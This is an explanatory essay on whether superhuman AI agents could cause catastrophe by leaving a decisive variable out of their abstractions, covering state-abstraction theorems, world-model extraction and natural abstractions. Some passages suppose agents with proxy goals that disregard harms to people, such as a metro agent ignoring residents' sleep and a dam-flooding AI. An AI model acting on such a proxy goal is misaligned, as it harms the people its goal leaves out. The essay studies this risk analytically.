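# Whether abstraction lets superhuman agents track everything that matters

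## The dispute and the terms it needs

In the study of decision-making, an abstraction is a mapping that groups many detailed states of the world into fewer coarse ones and discards the differences within each group. Weather charts and balance sheets are examples. People plan with abstractions because the world holds more detail than anyone can store. Artificial agents, which are systems that choose actions to achieve a goal, use them for the same reason. A superhuman agent outperforms the best human experts at predicting and planning in a given domain, but it is not all-knowing. This raises the question in AI safety of whether such an agent, if able to cause a catastrophe, could still cause one by oversight because its abstraction left out something its own goal depended on.

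Optimists think a superhuman agent is very unlikely to miss something that matters. Critics point to catastrophes caused by a variable that experts had left out for good reasons, and they doubt that a more capable agent would avoid such omissions. The two camps can easily end up arguing about different things, because "everything that matters" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies whose goal is at stake.

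### States, variables and goals on a transit map

The state of a city's metro at eight in the morning is a complete description of it at that moment: where every train is, how each tunnel curves, which rails have worn thin, which passengers are asleep. A variable is any feature of the state that can take different values, such as the number of stops between two stations. A passenger who wants to reach the museum with as few changes of train as possible has a goal, and only a few variables matter for it, mainly which stations each line serves and where the lines cross. The printed map keeps these variables but leaves out distance and depth. Many physically different networks would therefore share the same map, and the map is an abstraction because it groups them together. The passenger's world model is whatever in her head predicts what follows from an action, for example that if she takes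 the blue line four stops and changes, the museum will be two stops further.

A variable is relevant when its value changes which action best serves a stated goal. Walking distance between stations is irrelevant to this passenger on an ordinary day. But if the blue line closes, she has to choose between a long detour by train and a walk, and the better choice depends on the distance, which the map leaves out. For a passenger in a wheelchair with the same destination, a map that doesn't show lifts is inadequate even on an ordinary day. So an abstraction is good or bad only for a particular goal and range of circumstances.

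### The optimistic argument

Put in steps, the case for optimism runs like this:

1. Only a few variables bear on any one goal.
2. A good abstraction for that goal keeps those variables and discards the rest.
3. More capable agents find better abstractions.
4. So a sufficiently capable agent misses nothing important, and will not cause a catastrophe by oversight.

The claim that few variables matter has some support. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that form part of their own environment, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) remark that everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, the kind that contain tables and chairs. That is why people could keep their values while physicists revised their account of matter. But even if a goal involves only a few variables, those variables can have many causes. The museum visitor may care only about her arrival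 time, and a strike, a burst water main or a failed transformer can each change it. The optimist therefore needs the causes to be few, or at least to act through a few summaries. The natural abstraction hypothesis is roughly that this second condition holds for most physical systems.

Whether a good abstraction exists is a separate question. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram ties the usefulness of abstraction to whether we can make collective statements of the form "all big cats have…". He associates concepts with pockets of reducibility, where a shortcut predicts what a system will do without following it step by step. He adds that networks of these pockets can themselves be irreducible. If so, an agent could have excellent concepts for the trains, the power supply and the crowds, but no short way to work out what all three do together.

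The best-known support for the optimists comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). Pinker criticizes scenarios such as one in which an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. He calls them self-refuting because they require a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains yet "so imbecilic" that it wreaks havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He argues that the ability to choose an action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", rather than an extra feature that engineers might forget to install.

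This argument seems right about elementary blunders. An agent that can plan the diversion of a river has to predict where the water will go. The argument has much less force against blunders that the best experts would make with all the evidence in front of them. Part of the same essay also supports the critics. Pinker insists that no real system will be Laplace's demon, the imaginary being that knows every particle's position and momentum and computes the future from them. A real system learns about the world one domain at a time, at the pace at which events unfold, so its knowledge has gaps. To protect against them, Pinker relies mostly on measures outside the machine, namely incremental development, testing and a culture of safety, under which rates of industrial, domestic and transport deaths have fallen by more than 95 percent from their highs in the early twentieth century. That record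 is impressive, but it depends on feedback from accidents small enough for a society to survive and study.

The claim that capability brings better abstractions also needs to be limited to certain domains. *The bullseye framework*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that flaws which hurt an AI's performance in its own domain get weeded out, while flaws elsewhere persist. It gives the example of Bobby Fischer, whose conspiracy theories did not affect his chess. On this view, an agent's abstractions improve where bad ones hurt its performance, so ignoring a variable that matters once in a century goes uncorrected for the other ninety-nine years. The essay expresses scepticism about AI doom and predicts that such flaws would hamper an AI that tried to conquer the planet.

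### The reply

The critics' argument also has four steps:

1. An agent can judge which variables matter only by means of a model it already has.
2. A rare or new interaction can make a discarded variable decisive.
3. Powerful actions create new situations, in which such interactions are likelier and past data are a poorer guide.
4. So an agent can cause a catastrophe through a variable that it had good grounds to leave out, and greater capability does not by itself remove the danger.

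An agent can often tell that its model is incomplete because the model makes bad predictions, and a capable agent would presumably be quick to investigate them. The museum visitor cannot check whether tunnel depth matters without a model that includes depth, but she can notice that trains keep arriving late for no reason she understands and look for the cause. Optimists should worry about gaps that produce no surprises until the catastrophe itself. How common such gaps are is one of the central questions in the dispute.

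The claim about rare interactions is true but shows little on its own, because nearly anything can become decisive. An agent that suspects its model is incomplete can keep a margin of safety without knowing what the margin is for, as a bridge designer does. To show that the risk is serious, the critic needs some idea of how often a discarded variable becomes decisive and how often a margin would have absorbed the damage.

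Research on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, offers evidence of trouble in new situations. In the Cambridge doctoral thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) observes that simulators learned from data can be "pathologically incorrect" when an agent queries them outside that data. Jeen took a dataset of movements through a maze, deleted every leftward move, and trained agents to reach two goals. The standard agent overestimated the value of moves it had never seen and reached neither goal. A modified agent, which assigned low value to actions absent from the data, reached both. Each side can cite this result, because errors did gather around untried actions, as critics expect, but a simple rule of caution dealt with them. The rule worked because the agent represented the type of move that was unfamiliar. A situation that was new only in a variable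 the agent did not represent would look familiar to it.

### Why no agent inside the world can model all of it

Both arguments start from agents that simplify. Demski and Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use two characters to explain why even a very powerful machine would have to. Alexei plays a video game. He sits outside it, sees it through a screen, acts on it through a controller, and can hold the entire game in his mind along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Emmy is an embedded agent, and so is every person and computer.

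Self-reference adds to the difficulty of size. A complete model of the environment would have to contain the agent, including the agent's model, so the model would have to be as big as the whole agent. As they put it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." They also note that an agent smaller than the world might still know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions, but be able to work out the consequences only very approximately. An embedded agent can therefore have true beliefs about fundamentals, but it must leave most of their consequences uncomputed.

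This damages the usual theory of learning in a specific way. A Bayesian agent starts with a collection of hypotheses, gives each a prior probability, and shifts probability towards those that predict well. Many guarantees for such agents assume *realizability*, which means that the collection includes the true environment. An embedded agent cannot count on this. One guarantee survives. Charge the agent, for each prediction, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. Over a run of any length, its total charge exceeds that of any hypothesis h in the collection by at most

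log(1/π(h)),

where π(h) is the prior probability of h. With a prior of one in a thousand, the excess never passes about ten bits. So the agent predicts almost as well as the best hypothesis it has. If all of its hypotheses leave out groundwater, it predicts almost as well as the best model without groundwater, which may be very well indeed until the tunnel floods. Demski and Garrabrant list what can go wrong without realizability: probabilities may be badly calibrated, estimates of hidden variables may be poor, and the agent may fail to identify what causes what. The last of these matters most for choosing actions.

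In practice an embedded agent needs several models of the same world at different levels of detail, and a way to decide when to switch from a coarse model to a finer one. In their view, standard probability theory has no good account of that decision. The decision may be what matters most in this dispute, since an agent that always knew when to look closer could use very crude models the rest of the time.

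A related idea in machine learning is the *big world hypothesis* of Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton. As Jeen quotes it, in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment", can neither fully perceive the state of the world nor represent the best action for every state, and must learn to make sound decisions with limited understanding. A big world here is a problem that is complex relative to the agent's memory and computation. In economics, Leung draws a similar distinction in *Learning in a Small/Big World* by comparing the number of possible states with the size of the learner's memory.

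Javed and Sutton argue that the world grows more complex as computers grow, in answer to the objection that larger computers will be able to keep up with it. Jeen gives two reasons. More computation allows finer sensors, whose output is harder to simulate; a modern phone's camera can produce more data in a week than went into training the language model GPT-3. More computation also allows more complex agents, which have to be modelled too. Simulating a game of Go against a beginner requires only a model of nearly random play, but simulating one against AlphaZero, DeepMind's superhuman game-playing program, requires AlphaZero's whole strategy. Jeen contrasts this argument with the view that large neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and leaves open which will prove right.

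In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) prove the hypothesis for one class of worlds. These worlds can run any computation and apply the same local rule everywhere. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a finite patch of such a world. They prove that it is in the same position as an agent that sees only part of a world with infinitely many states, so it can't model everything, however large the patch. This is compatible with the optimist's claim that an agent can track everything that matters, because a finite patch might still hold every variable that bears on, say, running a metro.

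### Three ways to miss a variable

Suppose a city puts an agent in charge of its metro, with the goal of minimising average journey time. The agent could fail to act on something in three different ways.

Groundwater might be an *unrepresented variable*, one that the agent's model does not contain. The agent then has no way to predict from its model that water will enter a tunnel when the river rises. The condition of a pump might be an *unused variable*, one that the model contains or could supply but the agent ignores when it makes a decision. For example, the agent might have maintenance logs from which it could easily infer that the pump is failing, but never consult them when it sets the timetable. Sleep might be an *unvalued variable*, one that the agent can predict but gives no weight. The agent might predict very accurately how many residents the night trains will wake, and disregard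 the number because sleep does not affect journey times.

The three cases need different remedies. Better sensors or new concepts would help with the groundwater, and a better habit of checking would help with the pump, but more knowledge would not help the residents. Only the groundwater and pump cases are oversights. The residents' sleep matters to them but not to the agent's goal, so the agent has made no mistake by the standard of that goal.

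"Everything that matters" can mean everything that matters to the agent's goal or everything that matters to people. On the first reading, the optimistic argument at least has the right form. On the second, the conclusion doesn't follow unless the agent's goal covers what people want. If the agent has a *proxy goal*, one that stands in for what people want but differs from it somewhere, its best abstraction may drop exactly the variables people care about, because a good abstraction discards whatever the goal does not need. Pinker's dam story conflates the two readings. He describes an AI that floods the town "not caring about the people who drowned", which is an unvalued variable, but answers with a point about blunders. He adds that intelligence includes interpreting what a speaker intends, but he also writes that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something". By that principle, a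 machine could understand the intention perfectly and not want to fulfil it.

Some failures fit none of the three descriptions. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided the errors of several language models released in 2025 into bias, which repeats from run to run on the same task, and variance, which does not. Variance made up a larger share of the errors when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one model family, bigger models were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers expect unpredictable misbehaviour to cause some future AI failures that resemble industrial accidents. An agent that lacks a variable is more likely to make the same mistake every time, so running it again won't help. Its errors would show up mainly as bias, which this measure does not distinguish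 from the errors of an agent with the wrong goal.

### Which evidence can test which step

Mathematicians can test whether good abstractions exist by proving when merging states leaves the best action unchanged, and by working out what a learner with limited memory should discard. But mathematics cannot establish that a real metro or economy meets the conditions of such a theorem.

The natural way to test the claim that more capable agents find better abstractions is to compare weaker and stronger systems on the same task. Experiments can also probe the critics' claim about new situations, as Jeen's maze did. In both kinds of experiment, the experimenter has to know about a variable to score an agent for leaving it out, so variables that nobody has thought of go untested.

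Accident histories are the best evidence for the critics' first two steps, since an inquiry can show after the fact that competent people had good reasons to ignore a variable that proved decisive. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, because investigators study the bridge that fell and not the thousands of variables that engineers ignored without harm. The people in these histories were also human experts, so an optimist can fairly say that a superhuman agent would have noticed more.

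Incidents with AI agents involve the right kind of system and can show which kind of miss occurs in practice, if the records show what the agent had represented and what it consulted. The outcome alone often doesn't settle this, because a deleted database looks the same whether the agent didn't know about it, didn't check or didn't care. Outside narrow domains such as board games, the agents in both the experiments and the incidents have mostly fallen short of superhuman, so both sides have to extrapolate.

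## Theorems on when states can be merged without loss

The strongest formal support for the optimists comes from reinforcement learning. Researchers have proved exact conditions under which an agent can ignore large parts of a problem and still act as well as possible. But an agent usually has to know a great deal about the problem before it can check them.

### Decision processes and the value of an action

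Most of the results concern the *Markov decision process*, a mathematical model of a task in which an agent makes one choice after another. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. When γ is 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37 percent as much as the same reward now.

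A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the optimal policy collects the most discounted reward on average. The quantity Q*(s, a) is the total that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q*(s′, a′).

Here R is the reward and T is the probability of moving from s to s′. The sum is over all next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. An agent that knew Q* would not need to plan, since it could pick the action with the highest value. The goal affects Q* only through the rewards, so the same world has a different Q* for a different goal.

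Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent in a wide, empty hallway that has to reach an exit at the far end. Its state has two coordinates, one along the hallway and one across it. Going forward is always the best move, and the agent's position across the hallway doesn't affect how soon it arrives, so it can ignore that coordinate. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, built a version ten cells long and four wide. Merging the four cells at each point along its length reduces 40 states to 10 without worsening the agent's performance. A hallway of the same length but a million cells wide would also reduce to 10 states.

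### Which differences an agent can ignore

In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman ordered five criteria that earlier researchers had used for merging states, from strict to loose. Abel restates them along with the main result, which concerns an agent that solves the smaller, merged problem and applies the solution to the real one.

| An agent merges two states if they have | Is the solution still optimal? |
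|---|---|
| the same reward for every action, and the same probability of moving to each merged group | Yes |
| the same value for every action, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards | Yes |
| the same Q* for every action | Yes |
| the same best action, with the same value | Yes |
| the same best action | Not always |

The loosest criterion, which merges states that share a best action, can fail when an agent plans, because the agent values the merged state at a weighted average of the states inside it. Suppose the best action on each of two metro platforms is to board the next train, but the ride to the museum takes 5 minutes from the north platform and 45 from the south. A passenger who merges the platforms with equal weights expects a 25-minute ride from either one. If she is in a ticket hall that leads only to the south platform, and could walk to the museum in 35 minutes, she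 will take the train and arrive ten minutes later than she would have on foot. An agent may therefore need to track a variable that doesn't change the best action in a state, because the variable can change how good that state is to reach.

*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, shows how much the criterion for merging states matters. Its grid world has four variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. The agent can change the colour anywhere, for a penalty that depends on the current colour, but never has a reason to. If merged states must have equal Q* values, the abstraction keeps the colour, because the colour affects the value of an action the agent will never take. If they must share only the best action and its value, the abstraction drops the colour and keeps both coordinates. If they must share only the best action, it keeps a single coordinate,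 and the agent then plans badly.

All of these criteria depend on the true dynamics or the values that follow from them, and an agent in an unfamiliar world starts out knowing neither. Abel and colleagues point out that finding an exact abstraction often requires solving the original problem, which defeats the purpose of abstracting. Even with a complete description of the problem, finding the abstraction with the fewest states is NP-hard, according to a proof by Even-Dar and Mansour that Abel cites, so no known method is fast in every case.

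Walsh and colleagues, who proved the theorems, suggest a way to spread the computation across tasks. The agent solves some sample tasks, records every variable that mattered in at least one of them, and keeps those variables when it meets a new task of the same sort. With enough samples and a safe criterion, the solution stays optimal. But they warn that the recorded variables may not be sufficient if the samples are few or the new task is a rare one, which is a small-scale version of the critics' worry.

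### The price of merging states that are nearly alike

Exact matches are also scarce. In one test problem that Abel and colleagues used, with 100 states and random transitions, no two states have identical Q* values, so exact merging does not shrink the problem at all. They therefore let an agent merge two states when the Q* values differ by at most a tolerance ε for every action. They assume a finite number of states and scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, an agent that plans optimally with the merged states loses at most

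2ε/(1 − γ)²

compared with the optimal policy, whichever state it starts from.

The formula contains a square because errors accumulate twice. Merging can make the agent's estimate of an action's value wrong by as much as ε/(1 − γ), because small errors about each future step add up. When the agent compares two actions, it may overrate one by that amount and underrate the other by the same amount, so a single choice can lose it 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. The agent can lose this much at every step, and summing the discounted losses multiplies the total by another 1/(1 − γ).

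With a tolerance of 0.01 and a discount of 0.99, the bound on the loss is 0.02/0.0001, or 200. An agent that earned the maximum reward of 1 at every step forever would collect only 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, so the bound is twice the largest possible loss. Abel and colleagues call the bound meaningless in that range. At this discount, the tolerance must be below 0.005 for the bound to rule anything out, and no more than 0.00005 for it to limit the loss to 1 percent of the maximum.

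An agent that does not know Q* might instead compare rewards and transition probabilities, which it can estimate from experience. The corresponding bound is much weaker because it grows with the number of states. With 1,000 states and the same discount, merged states would have to match to within about 0.00000005 for the bound to rule anything out.

These are worst cases, and actual losses can be far smaller. Abel and colleagues computed Q* for five small problems with a discount of 0.95, merged states at increasing tolerances and measured how well the agent did. In two of the problems, the agent kept all or nearly all of its reward while the number of states fell. In Taxi, where the agent drives passengers to their destinations, the reward held steady up to a tolerance of roughly 0.02 and then collapsed. Their explanation is that once a merger hides something the agent needs to finish the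 trip, it can't earn any reward. In the random problem, the reward declined smoothly because many different policies were almost as good as the best one. Launching a rocket or running a reactor seems more like Taxi than like the random problem, where a slightly worse abstraction gives slightly worse results.

### When the goal changes

If the agent in Abel's hallway had to reach a charging point in the middle instead of the exit, it would need to know where it was in the charger's row. It must go right if it is to the left of the charger, and left if it is to the right. An agent that has merged the whole row can't tell which side it is on. The abstraction that was perfect for reaching the exit is therefore useless for reaching the charger, although the hallway's dynamics haven't changed.

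Grimm and colleagues made this dependence on purpose precise in 2020 with the idea of *value equivalence*. The definition starts from a set of policies and a set of functions that assign a value to each state. A model is value equivalent to the world if, for every one of those policies and functions, it gives the same sum of expected reward and discounted average value of the next state. The model may be false in other ways. If a passenger's train stops at one of two platforms with equal probability, and she can leave equally easily from both, then a model in which it always stops at the first platform is value equivalent for her. If only the second platform has a lift, the model is not value equivalent for a passenger in a wheelchair. Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence explains the performance of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games without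 access to their rules.

They also prove that fewer models qualify as the sets of policies and functions grow, and that when the sets include everything, only a perfect model of the environment qualifies. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) reasonably holds that a model, by definition, need capture only selected properties relevant to its purpose. But an agent with many purposes has to capture the properties relevant to all of them, and if it has too little memory for that, it has to choose among them. So even if few variables matter for any one goal, many may matter across all the goals people might give a general agent.

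### What competence at many goals requires

If serving many goals takes an accurate model, then an agent that does serve many goals must have one, which supports the optimist. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind. It implies that agents with sufficiently broad abilities cannot do without an internal model, contrary to the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it.

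The setting is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and no rewards. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities do not change over time. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. An agent is competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

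In the proof, a researcher estimates probabilities by offering the agent bets. For example, she might want to know how often pressing a button opens a door. She gives the agent a goal that requires it to step left or right and then press the button a hundred times. If it steps left, it meets the goal if the door opens at most 30 times, and if it steps right, it meets the goal if the door opens more than 30 times. The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so its first step shows which outcome is more likely. The researcher repeats this with thresholds other than 30 until she finds where the agent switches sides, which gives her an estimate of the probability. She does this without looking inside the agent, so in this sense the model is present in the agent's behaviour, whether or not the agent uses it to plan.

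For a transition with true probability P, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The error shrinks as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it does comparatively well on long enough goals. This supports the optimist's claim that more capable agents have better models. The proof requires competence at only n fairly simple goals, so learning a modest set of tasks can supply the knowledge for many others. But Richens and colleagues show that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can act optimally without its behaviour revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

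The guarantee is weakest for rare transitions, which are the ones that most worry the critics. For an agent that handles goals of up to 100 subgoals with a shortfall of 10 percent, the formula gives an error of at most 0.075 on a transition that occurs half the time, so the recovered model is roughly right. If the transition has a probability of 0.0001, the error can be as large as 0.0015, which is fifteen times the probability itself, so a model that treats the transition as impossible still satisfies the bound. To exclude such a model, even an agent with no shortfall would have to handle goals of about 20,000 subgoals. Richens and colleagues conclude more generally that for any agent with a limited horizon, there can be low-probability transitions that it is not required to learn, although it may learn them anyway.

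The definition of competence also treats every failure alike, regardless of how much harm it does. If a disaster has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of happening and can happen only once during a task, ignoring it lowers an agent's chance of success by at most about one ten-thousandth, so the agent would still score almost perfectly.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered models from agents that broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The average error still fell as the agents managed longer sequences. This makes the result more credible for realistic agents, but an average over all transitions is little guide to the error on the rarest ones. Experiments on larger trained systems are needed to find out what their models leave out. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes,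 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that the agent sees only in part. For agents that choose partly at random, the new bound includes a term of 1/n that does not shrink with the probability of the event. For an event with probability 0.0001, that term alone is larger than the probability until n reaches 10,000.

The extraction method might also help people supervise a capable agent, since they could recover its model and check it for mistakes. They would find errors about common events. But if the agent can handle only a hundred subgoals, they couldn't be sure of distinguishing a disaster it considers impossible from one it expects once in ten thousand tries.

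### A contaminant that appears one day in ten thousand

Suppose that an agent runs a city's water supply and chooses each day between two actions. Action A pays 1 on a normal day and −1,000,000 on a day when a certain contaminant is in the water, which happens with probability 0.0001. Action B always pays 0.9. If the agent can detect the contaminant in time, it should choose A on clean days and B on the others. The best action differs, so even the loosest criterion keeps clean and contaminated states apart. If the agent can't detect it, the average payment from A is

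0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 1,000,000 ≈ −99,

and it should always choose B. Either way the contaminant is relevant to the agent's own goal, and an exact abstraction has to take account of it.

Approximate guarantees need more care here, because the theorem about them assumes rewards between 0 and 1. When the payments are rescaled to that range, an agent that always chooses A loses about 0.0001 a day compared with one that always chooses B. With a discount of 0.99, its total loss is about 0.01 out of a possible 100. A guarantee that the agent will lose at most 1 percent of the maximum would permit this policy, since it allows a loss about 100 times as large. Near-optimality is therefore a weak assurance when the range of payments includes a catastrophe.

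The larger problem is learning that the contaminant exists. The chance that 1,000 days pass without it is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the agent needs about 30,000 days of records, or 82 years. Until it sees the contaminant, A appears to be better by 0.1 every day and all of the agent's predictions come true, so it has no surprise to prompt a search for a missing variable.

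The danger arises when the contaminant is an unrepresented variable, not merely when the agent has never met it. Suppose the agent has never met the contaminant, but its model includes the possibility and the harm it would do. A is then the better choice only if the probability of contamination is below about one in ten million, and nobody could conclude that from 1,000 clean days. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple estimation method that starts by treating every probability as equally likely, puts the chance of contamination on the next day at 1 in 1,002, so the agent would choose B by a wide margin. If the contaminant is unrepresented, a general fear of unknown disasters would not help the agent much, since it would have no more reason to expect one from A than from B.

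Optimists can reply that no capable agent learns only by counting days. It would also know some chemistry, read about other cities and examine how the waterworks are built. Suppose it works out that the contaminant can get into the water only if a valve sticks and a filter fails on the same day, and that each happens about one day in a hundred. It needs only about 300 days of records to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a given fault. If the faults are independent, it can multiply their rates to get 0.0001 without ever having seen contaminated water. Even if that estimate were several hundred times too low, the agent would still choose B. I think this reply is strong, and it explains why human engineers can design against accidents that have never happened.

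The estimate may be too low because it assumes that the valve and filter fail independently. If a flood can both jam the valve and ruin the filter, the true probability of contamination could be as high as one in a hundred, a hundred times the estimate. The agent still chooses B in this example, but with less extreme payments the error could reverse its choice. Causal knowledge lets an agent predict events it has never seen, provided its model includes the causes that connect them.

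Competence at many goals does not guarantee such knowledge. Richens and colleagues consider a world with two variables, X and Y, in which X influences Y at the same moment. An agent can pursue any goal optimally if it knows the probabilities of how each action changes the pair, and those probabilities are almost always equally consistent with Y influencing X. The agent can therefore master new goals in a familiar world without knowing which variable influences the other. Adapting to changes in the world itself requires more. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to cope with a large enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model. An agent without one could run the waterworks very well in all the conditions it had met and still not know how a flood would affect the valve and the filter.

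## The natural abstraction hypothesis and natural latents

The theorems on merging states take a goal as given and show which differences an agent can ignore. John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), starts from the physical world instead. He thinks that most details of a system make no predictable difference to anything far away, whatever an agent's goal. If he is right, an agent could find most of the variables worth tracking before solving its particular problem, and would have some reason to trust a coarse model.

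### Three claims about distant effects

Wentworth set out the natural abstraction hypothesis as three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The first, *abstractability*, is that for most systems, the information relevant to distant things fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions (roughly, separate quantities) than the system itself. For example, a cylinder of air contains an enormous number of molecules, but an engineer can usually predict how hard it will push on a piston from its temperature, pressure and volume. The second, *human-compatibility*, is that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, such as trees and temperatures. The third, *convergence*, is that many kinds of mind learn approximately the same summaries.

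*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review and critique of this research, illustrates this with a cat chasing a mouse. To escape, the mouse can ignore the movement of single hairs in the cat's fur, because noise drowns out such small effects before they reach it in a usable form. The cat's position and direction have more stable effects and would matter for many other goals too, which is why Wentworth expects different minds to track the same things.

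Each claim would help the optimist in a different way. If abstractability holds, an agent can discard nearly all information about a distant system and still predict how that system will affect what the agent cares about. Human-compatibility would let people check the agent's model, because the model would use concepts they understand. If convergence holds, a capable agent of unfamiliar design is unlikely to lack a concept that people find obvious.

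Wentworth also argues that low-dimensional summaries must be fairly common, since science could not otherwise work the way it does. This seems right for mechanics and chemistry. But scientists make the most progress where they can find good summaries, so their successes are weaker evidence about the parts of the world where they have made little progress.

### What survives a long chain of messages

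In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth treats the physical world as a game of telephone, in which players whisper a message along a line. The words are usually unrecognisable by the end, but the length of the message may survive because most players pass on something about as long as what they heard.

Suppose someone wants to infer a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. Call the toaster's state M₀, and the states of successive layers of air around it M₁, M₂ and so on. The toaster affects each layer only through the layer before it. Mutual information, the number of bits that knowledge of one thing provides about another, therefore cannot rise from layer to layer. It cannot fall below zero either, so it must eventually level off, possibly at zero. From then on, each layer preserves practically all the information about the toaster that the previous layer contained.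 Wentworth proves that this requires some feature of each layer to equal a matching feature of the next:

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁).

The function f extracts the feature, and the equality may hold only in the limit of many layers. Wentworth calls such an equality a *deterministic constraint*. Over a long enough chain, information either survives through a deterministic constraint or disappears. The layers can also be moments in time. In a sealed box of gas, the energy, volume and number of molecules stay the same from one moment to the next, while collisions soon scramble everything else about the molecules.

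Another of his examples shows how a detail can survive even though no step preserves it perfectly. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original and throws the original away, then cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds an independent error, so any one string from a late generation gives a poor estimate of the original length. But the errors increasingly cancel out in the average of a whole generation. In the limit, that average estimates the original length with a typical error no larger than that of a single cut.

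One reader commented under *The Telephone Theorem* that the mathematics seemed close to a tautology, because it amounts to observing that nothing can keep losing information forever. The reader's more serious objection was that the theorem concerns what distant layers retain about one fixed thing, whereas someone may want to predict many different distant things. If each depends on a different nearby feature, it is unclear whether any nearby detail is safe to discard. The same difficulty applies to an agent with many goals.

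### When two agents must share a variable

Two agents that predict the same events may have models that work quite differently inside, a worry the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an agent can still be certain that another agent's model contains one of its own concepts.

The natural latents argument involves two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in two parts of the world. Each agent explains the observations with *latent variables*, quantities in its model that it does not observe directly. The argument depends mainly on two conditions on such a variable.

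A variable satisfies *mediation* if, once an agent knows its value, neither part of a system gives any further information about the other. The bias of a die mediates between separate sets of rolls, because a run of sixes in one set is a reason to expect more sixes in the other only for someone who does not already know the bias. A variable satisfies *redundancy* if an agent can work out its value from either part alone, as someone can tell a bicycle's colour from any small patch of its frame. A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions.

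Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Measuring any moderately large chunk of the gas gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so redundancy approximately holds. Once an agent knows the temperature, the exact motions of the molecules in one chunk give practically no information about those in another chunk some distance away, so mediation approximately holds too.

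Their main theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Bob has no concept of temperature, but describes the gas in some other way that accounts for everything two chunks have in common. Either chunk by itself reveals the temperature, so the temperature is one of the things they have in common. Anyone who knew Bob's variables could therefore calculate the temperature in principle. It follows that a natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, since every other mediator contains all of its information. It is also the largest redundant variable, and any two natural latents for the same parts carry the same information.

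Wentworth and Lorell then prove that only a natural latent gives Alice this assurance. Bob could use the complete state of the first chunk as his latent variable. This trivially satisfies mediation, because someone who knows everything about the first chunk can learn nothing more about it from the second. To be sure of calculating her variable from whatever Bob uses, Alice must therefore be able to calculate it from the first chunk alone. Bob could also use the second chunk, so she must be able to calculate it from that alone too, which is what redundancy requires.

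The theorem guarantees that certain concepts translate between agents, but an optimist needs to show that an agent's model omits nothing decisive for its goal. The theorem does not involve goals, actions or harms, and its guarantee covers only what the two parts share. Agents can also agree with each other while omitting the same decisive fact. For example, Alice and Bob may both run metros, agree perfectly about the trains, and translate every concept they have into each other's terms, but both of their tunnels can still flood if neither has thought of groundwater.

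### How much an approximation can hide

Real variables rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure errors in bits of entropy, a measure of uncertainty on which the result of a fair coin toss counts as one bit. When someone knows the mediator, the uncertainty that remains about the redundant variable is at most

ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med is the error in the mediation condition and ε_red is the error in the redundancy condition.

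In their worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is the side that came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. The median is almost redundant, because the second batch is nearly always enough to tell which side came up more often in the first. On average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain. Nearly all of it comes from the roughly 6 percent of coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, for which the more frequent side is close to a toss-up. The theorem implies that the bias determines Carol's median to within about 0.12 bits.

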